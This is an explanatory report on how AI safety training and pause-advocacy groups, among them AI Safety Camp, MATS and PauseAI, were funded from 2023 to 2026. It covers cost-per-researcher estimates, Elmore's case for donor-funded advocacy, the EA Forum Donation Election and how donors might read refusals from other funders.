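Open Philanthropy had hardly considered the camp. Ellen said that the organizers had not applied for a regular grant because the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's programs, which supported university courses, individuals early in their careers and programs that selected "highly talented" young people. Early in 2023 they had sent a short application to replace the frozen FTX money, but Open Philanthropy rejected it. Ellen had also heard that another training group had to change its research focus to please Open Philanthropy's staff, which he and Linsefors were not willing to do. He suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies hadn't helped. This is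 only the organizers' account, but if it is roughly right, the lack of Open Philanthropy money was very weak evidence about the camp's quality.

Habryka's harshest criticism came a year after the 2023–24 campaign, under the January 2025 appeal for the eleventh edition. Habryka's main reason for not supporting the camp was Ellen's conduct and arguments. Habryka had also heard from many people close to the camp that it had got worse, and guessed that its closure would be slightly good. Linsefors replied that Ellen had not accepted any project she herself would have rejected. Bushnaq, who also thought Ellen was wrong about the limits of control, donated again.

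### How much does a new researcher cost?

The organizers' best figure came from Arb Research, a consultancy they had paid $10,000 to assess the camp. Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all virtual. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or related fields left eight, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps, and four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal. The rate falls to 1.6% if nobody who didn't reply would have said the same. Their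 final estimate was 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

To calculate a cost, they assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000. The first two rows of the table show their results, and the third shows the same calculation using the 1.6% rate.

| Participants who become new researchers | Cost per researcher, $60,000 camp | Cost per researcher, $300,000 camp |
|---|---|---|
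| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | about $38,000 | about $188,000 |

The published range combines the cheaper camp with the lower rate and the more expensive camp with the higher rate. Those are reasonable middle cases, but the full range for rates of 5% to 10% is $6,000 to $60,000. The tenth edition actually cost $189,000, which gives a range of about $19,000 to $38,000 by the same method.

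Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group, and the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have entered the field that year anyway. The survey asked people about this, but they can only guess what they would have done without the camp. Another eight of the 24 said the camp had merely nudged them in a direction they were already going. Holton and Yagudin also did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, which matters a lot if a few people do most of the valuable work.

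Credit is also hard to divide between the two programs. In a comment on the assessment, Kidd noted that several researchers had passed through both the camp and MATS. One of them, who posts as jacquesthibs, had left a job, done the camp, attended MATS twice and then lived on research funding. If each program counts him in full, he is counted as two new researchers. Apollo could be counted twice too, since both programs list it among their alumni's achievements. Kidd also said that MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, so cost per new researcher would be a poor measure of MATS.

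Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, thought that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. Holton replied that the main figures came from three similar virtual camps. That makes the figures more consistent with one another, but it doesn't answer Habryka's objection, because donors in 2024 were paying for a later format with different research leads.

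The assessors were not entirely independent either. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni. Sam Holton, who led the investigation, had no connection with the camp, and he and Yagudin disclosed the directors' ties. But they named Leech as a typical researcher the camp had produced, and the camp listed Arb among the organizations that grew out of it. Habryka doubted that people often make strong negative public statements about whoever is paying them. Linsefors answered that the organizers had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and were unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found.

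The assessment makes it plausible that the camp brought some people into AI safety at low cost. Holton had expected to find almost no one whose path had really changed, but found several clear examples. The dollar figure is much less reliable, and a donor in January 2024 would have done better to ask whether the new research leads were any good.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The January 2025 appeal set a lower minimum of $15,000, enough to keep the organizers available to support about ten projects. A full eleventh edition with 25 projects needed $40,000. Linsefors was taking a break from organizing, and Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, took over the technical projects. Austin Chen of Manifund made a small donation but was puzzled that other funders weren't more interested, and wondered whether the camp had declined or was just bad at fundraising.

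The eleventh edition went ahead, and the camp's finances improved later in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations. All of it came from one of the SFF's three groups of evaluators, and the main group recommended nothing. The three evaluators in the group that supported the camp included Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had put it at the top of his recommended talent programs in November 2024. In the same round, the main group recommended $289,000 for MATS, which is more than MATS seems to have raised from all its Manifund donors by late 2024.

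For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs, including salaries, and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead. The SFF would match donations dollar for dollar until March 31, 2026. AI Safety Camp explained on its donation page that the SFF would otherwise keep the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere, so the match brought the camp extra money, though probably at the expense of other SFF grantees. Donors had claimed $60,000 of the $110,000 in matching funds when AI Safety Camp repeated the appeal on the EA Forum.

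## What did the pause campaigners ask for, and how did donors choose among the appeals?

AI Safety Camp and MATS mostly trained people to do research on making advanced AI safe. Some activists doubted that this research would finish in time, so they asked for money to build public support for a pause on frontier AI, meaning a halt to training more powerful models until somebody knows how to control them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The response convinced these activists that ordinary voters would listen.

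Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, left a job researching wild animal welfare to organize for a pause. In July 2023 she asked for $85,000 on Manifund. The budget was $50,000 for six months' salary (including about $10,000 in self-employment tax), $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events and supplies, and a $15,000 buffer. Her model was environmentalism, which has many supporters who are not experts but understand the main issues and vote on them. AI safety had no such supporters, and Elmore thought that "pause until it's safe" was a simple enough message to recruit some.

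Elmore also described how the campaign might do harm. The technical objection she took most seriously was hardware overhang. If a pause stopped companies from using more computing power but researchers kept finding better algorithms, AI could improve suddenly when the pause ended. She still saw no better option, because she did not think anyone would solve the alignment problem without more time.

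Manifund is a charity, and US law limits how much lobbying charities can pay for. Elmore rewrote the proposal to include only activities that a charity could fund, but in a comment on Manifund (2023) she still worried that it was out of scope. Manifund was also unsure, and eventually drew up a special contract for her. Austin Chen of Manifund supported her with part of his regranting budget. He spent only half of that budget on public applications and divided that half among four projects, so if he had the usual $50,000 or so, he gave her a small part of what she wanted.

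Most of her early support seems to have come from elsewhere. Greg Colbourn gave her enough money for two months. Elmore later wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 had allowed her to quit her job, and that she had also received a Lightspeed grant. Her GoFundMe page, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, has raised $7,356 from 33 donors, an average of about $223.

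### Why Elmore wanted small donors to pay for politics

On November 14, 2023, Elmore argued on the EA Forum that individuals were better placed than foundations to fund political advocacy in the US. Most grantmakers in effective altruism are 501(c)(3) charities, which can do or fund only limited lobbying, and many avoid it altogether. 501(c)(4) organizations can lobby much more freely, but gifts to them, unlike gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, aren't tax-deductible.

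Elmore pointed out that many small donors don't benefit from the charitable deduction anyway. In 2023 a single American could take a standard deduction of $13,850 without giving anything to charity. Someone who gives $6,000 and has no other deductible expenses therefore pays the same tax whether the money goes to a charity, a lobbying group or an individual activist.

Elmore's argument is weaker for richer donors. Mortgage interest and state taxes also count toward the total that must exceed the standard deduction, so many high earners would lose a tax benefit by funding a lobbyist. One commenter made a similar point about people who take well-paid jobs to donate.

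Elmore also suggested giving money directly to individuals, who generally owe tax on grants but not on gifts. Linch, the LTFF fund manager, replied that middlemen were cheap, because EA Funds had spent about $700,000 on overhead in a year when it distributed more than $30 million. Linch also thought few readers would ever owe gift tax, since gifts of up to $17,000 per recipient per year were exempt and a lifetime allowance of about $13 million covered anything above that. Elmore wasn't sure enough of the rules to repeat this as advice.

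When asked where to give, Elmore named herself and the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group. Her July budget was out of date by then. She would soon need to hire people but had not worked out the cost. So although she explained well in her post why a certain kind of donor might fund advocacy, those donors could learn little from it about what their next $1,000 would buy.

At the time Elmore worked independently, although she sometimes used the branding of PauseAI, a volunteer network that Joep Meindertsma had started on Discord earlier in 2023. PauseAI became a Dutch foundation on February 13, 2024. Its accounts do not cover 2023 because its first accounting period began on that date, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Elmore later founded PauseAI US, a separate legal entity with its own donations and budget.

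### Marginal Funding Week

Elmore's post appeared on the first day of Marginal Funding Week, which the EA Forum ran from November 14 to 21. The organizers asked groups to explain what they would do with extra money, to help readers decide where to donate and how to vote in a later election. AI safety was a small part of the week. *Marginal Funding Week (Giving Season 2023)* lists 21 posts, and apart from the LTFF's and Elmore's, most are about animals, global health or effective altruism itself. MATS and some smaller groups wrote short notes in a shared thread.

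| Group | What extra money would buy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 15 more scholars, with up to seven more mentors | $21,000 per scholar |
| PIBBSS, which applies ideas about natural intelligence to AI safety | at least two more researchers for six months | $35,000 each |
| CEEALAR, a hostel for people studying or changing careers, many of them in AI safety | staying open after its remaining three months of money | $15,500 a month for about 20 residents |
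| LTFF | grants it had narrowly rejected | $5,000 to $50,000 in its first four examples |
| Elmore | her own salary, and later employees | no new budget |

Donors could compare the first three by the monthly cost of supporting one person, which was about $9,400 at MATS, $5,800 at PIBBSS and $775 at CEEALAR. But MATS included mentoring, while CEEALAR mainly offered cheap accommodation, so donors would still have to guess how much more a MATS scholar would achieve.

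The groups wrote these descriptions themselves, and readers had little time to check them. When a commenter asked PIBBSS for its research results, it linked to a retrospective that came out too late to help that year's donors. The week was still useful because groups had to describe the next person they would support, and it is harder to be vague about that than about a mission.

### The Donation Election

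Forum users could also pay into a shared fund and vote on who should get it. The fund reached $34,856, including $5,000 in matching money from the team that ran the Forum. Only people who had opened an account before October 22, 2023, could vote, and 341 of them voted.

Each voter divided points among any of the 24 candidates, and the organizers scaled the points so that every voter had equal weight. They then eliminated the candidate with the fewest points and scaled up the points each voter had given to the remaining candidates. For example, if someone had given 60 points to the eliminated candidate and 40 to another, all 100 would go to the other. The organizers repeated this until three candidates remained, then split the money in proportion to their points. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works across several causes, won $12,848. Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities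 won $11,351, and the Animal Welfare Fund won $10,657.

The LTFF came fourth and got nothing. It had started in second place with 10% of the points, ahead of two of the eventual winners. But only 28% of voters had given it any points, compared with 33% to 41% for the winners, so it probably gained less as other candidates dropped out. The LTFF's supporters were more likely than any other candidate's to have ranked their choice first, but the voting rule favored broader support. A rough recount using ranked-choice voting gave the same top four.

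The only other candidate focused on AI safety was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organizations, which came 15th with 3% of the initial points. Lizka (2023) wrote in *Meet the candidates in the Forum’s Donation Election (2023)* that MIRI would use extra money for more technical research and public outreach, but gave no amounts. That page listed MATS and PIBBSS only as other projects to consider. Neither Elmore nor AI Safety Camp was a candidate.

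Some voters who cared about AI risk voted for other causes. Several people worked in one field and gave to another, often because they thought their own field needed talent more than money. One voter who worked on AI risk chose animal charities, partly to show that animal welfare belonged at the center of effective altruism. Another thought work on catastrophic risks was hard to evaluate and not short of money. Many voters praised Rethink Priorities for its detailed funding request, which suggests that a good appeal could win votes.

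The result is weak evidence about where money would do the most good. Voters were fairly heavy Forum users, and only 16 said the season's activities had changed their priorities noticeably or totally. The sums involved were also small. A winner's share of about $11,000 would have been less than 1% of what the LTFF's donors had already contributed toward its match.

### Should donors choose a fund or a project?

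A fund manager can compare hundreds of applications, but a donor usually sees only a few posts by people who want money, which makes their claims hard to judge. When Elmore appealed for funding, for example, Manifund's newsletter called her record "stellar". A commenter who liked her work objected that this was hagiography. Elmore partly agreed, and said that her research at Rethink Priorities had not been unusually impactful within her field. Another reader was less likely to give because they didn't have time to work out how much Manifund was exaggerating.

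Published rankings also had gaps. GiveWiki (2023) said that more than 50 donors with over $700,000 to give wanted to follow its recommendations. But it lacked good data on how much each project had already raised, and told donors to check whether a project still needed money.

The best argument for giving directly is that a donor sometimes knows more than the fund does. Lucius Bushnaq, who gave AI Safety Camp €5,000, was still working on research he had started there. A commenter who thought alumni were best placed to judge the camp asked whether others could rescue it, and was told that the organizers had already contacted alumni and received some donations. Direct donors can also support lobbying that a charitable fund must avoid.

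In her later plea for votes, Elmore added that a small donation matters more to a tiny group, because an established fund will survive without it. This is true, but it is a reason to give only if the tiny group is worth saving. A donor with no special knowledge probably did better with a fund, if they trusted its managers, while someone in Bushnaq's position had good reason to give directly.

Donors on Manifund mostly preferred funding projects to adding to regrantors' budgets. Manifund had hoped that its regrantors' good choices would persuade other people to add to those budgets, but very little money came in this way. Some donors chose a project themselves but could draw on a regrantor's judgment. The largest independent gift of 2023, for example, was $25,000 from Dylan Mavrides to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and it completed a grant that a regrantor had started, according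 to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

### Research and training, or advocacy?

Elmore argued that advocacy was needed because AI safety groups were trying to influence companies from the inside without any pressure from outside. People in the field had told her they avoided annoying the AI companies for fear of losing their cooperation. She thought safety tests designed under those conditions could never be very good. She also believed that corporate campaigns for farm animals succeeded partly because louder groups such as PETA made the campaigns' demands look moderate. By the same logic, a demand for a pause could help milder regulation pass even if no pause happened.

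Some donors reached a similar view because they expected powerful AI soon. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) sees "a disturbingly high probability" that alignment research will not solve the problem before superintelligent AI arrives, and favors campaigns for a pause or slowdown. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* argues that research is already well funded compared with political work, so individuals should fund lobbying groups even if they lose the tax deduction.

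On the other side, a pause is only useful if people use the time to make AI safe, and those people need training. Donors could see roughly what research money bought, such as one more MATS scholar. A critic of Manifund's praise for Elmore expected her to mostly fail because most advocacy does, although he accepted that the grant might still look reasonable afterward. Others feared that public campaigns would make AI safety a partisan issue, which would be hard to reverse.

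Linda Linsefors of AI Safety Camp thought that alignment was probably possible but would take more time, so she welcomed projects to slow AI down as long as their side effects were not too bad. Her rule for choosing projects was "lets try everything".

The evidence from 2023 doesn't fit the claim that research had enough money very well, since the LTFF was rejecting applicants it liked and MATS had room for more scholars. But advocacy was clearly more neglected. On Manifund, technical AI safety projects received $1.57 million that year, while AI governance projects, a category much broader than protest, received $112,000. An extra dollar does more good in a neglected area only if the work there succeeds at all, and in 2023 AI protests had almost no track record to judge by.

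### Is a refusal a warning?

Benjamin Todd argued in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that Open Philanthropy could easily overlook individual grants, anything urgent, and new organizations needing less than $250,000. He wanted smaller donors to act as "angel donors", who find promising groups early and then pass them on to Open Philanthropy to expand.

But the groups that appeal to the public include many that professional funders have examined and rejected. Thomas Kwa raised this concern about AI Safety Camp, and a commenter raised it about PauseAI US a year later. Bushnaq replied to Kwa that he had "not been all that impressed" with the competence of AI safety funders, so he did not learn much from their refusals.

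How much a refusal matters depends on why the funder said no. Suppose that half of the projects seeking funding are good, and that a careful funder rejects 40% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. After one refusal, the chance that a project is good falls from one half to one third. After three independent refusals, it is one ninth. But a funder that turns down all lobbying for legal reasons rejects good and bad projects equally, so its refusal leaves the chance at one half.

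Most of Elmore's difficulties in 2023 were of this legal kind, and donors could largely ignore them. AI Safety Camp was a harder case because a grantmaker had judged its projects weak, although two of the rejections it received were not independent. Donors would have learned more by asking a group who had rejected it and why than by counting the rejections.

### Who actually gave the money

Manifund's open call attracted 150 projects in 2023, and about 40 individuals gave them a total of $95,000, under 5% of the $2 million in grants that went through the site that year. One anonymous donor had agreed to provide about $1.5 million for Manifund's five largest regrantors.

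Even the individual giving was concentrated. Manifund's top ten individual donors gave $100,740. This is more than the $95,000 total, so the ranking presumably also includes some of the $40,000 that outside investors put into impact certificates, through which people fund a project in return for a share of any later prize. If so, ten people supplied about three quarters of the outside money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, had an even more lopsided fundraiser. CLR (2023) lists four gifts, all anonymous: €350,000, $200,000, $50,000 and £30. The three large gifts totaled about $630,000, more than six times what Manifund's open call raised from about 40 people. A public appeal could therefore succeed by reaching just two or three rich readers.

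### How the pause groups have been funded since

By the next giving season, in November 2024, PauseAI US had money only until the end of the year, and asked for $150,000 to last until mid-2025. PauseAI US (2024) said it had received several of the SFF's speculation grants but, to Elmore's surprise, nothing in the main round. Elmore also said Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". Some commenters suspected that funders with investments in AI companies were biased against a pause. They mentioned Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's main donor, who had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, but another commenter replied that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on SFF grants.

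The appeal raised $100,000 in 12 donations, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US*. One person gave $90,000 of it as a bitcoin, and the other 11 gifts averaged about $900. PauseAI US then became its own tax-exempt charity and no longer needed Manifund to process its donations. It later wrote on its Manifund profile that it had stopped working with the site over the hiring of Caroline Ellison, who was convicted for her part in the FTX fraud.

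By then PauseAI US had three full-time employees, while the international PauseAI had none and relied on volunteers. In December 2025, PauseAI (2025) was trying to raise €21,000, with a donation match, to pay stipends to at least ten volunteers in 2026.

PauseAI has since hired a professional team, and in mid-2026 it warned that its money would run out that October. It said it had operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023 and had organized groups in more than 15 countries. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. One commenter objected that donors could not judge the appeal without an account of PauseAI US, which PauseAI had mentioned only as a separate organization. PauseAI promised to say more about the two organizations' shared history.
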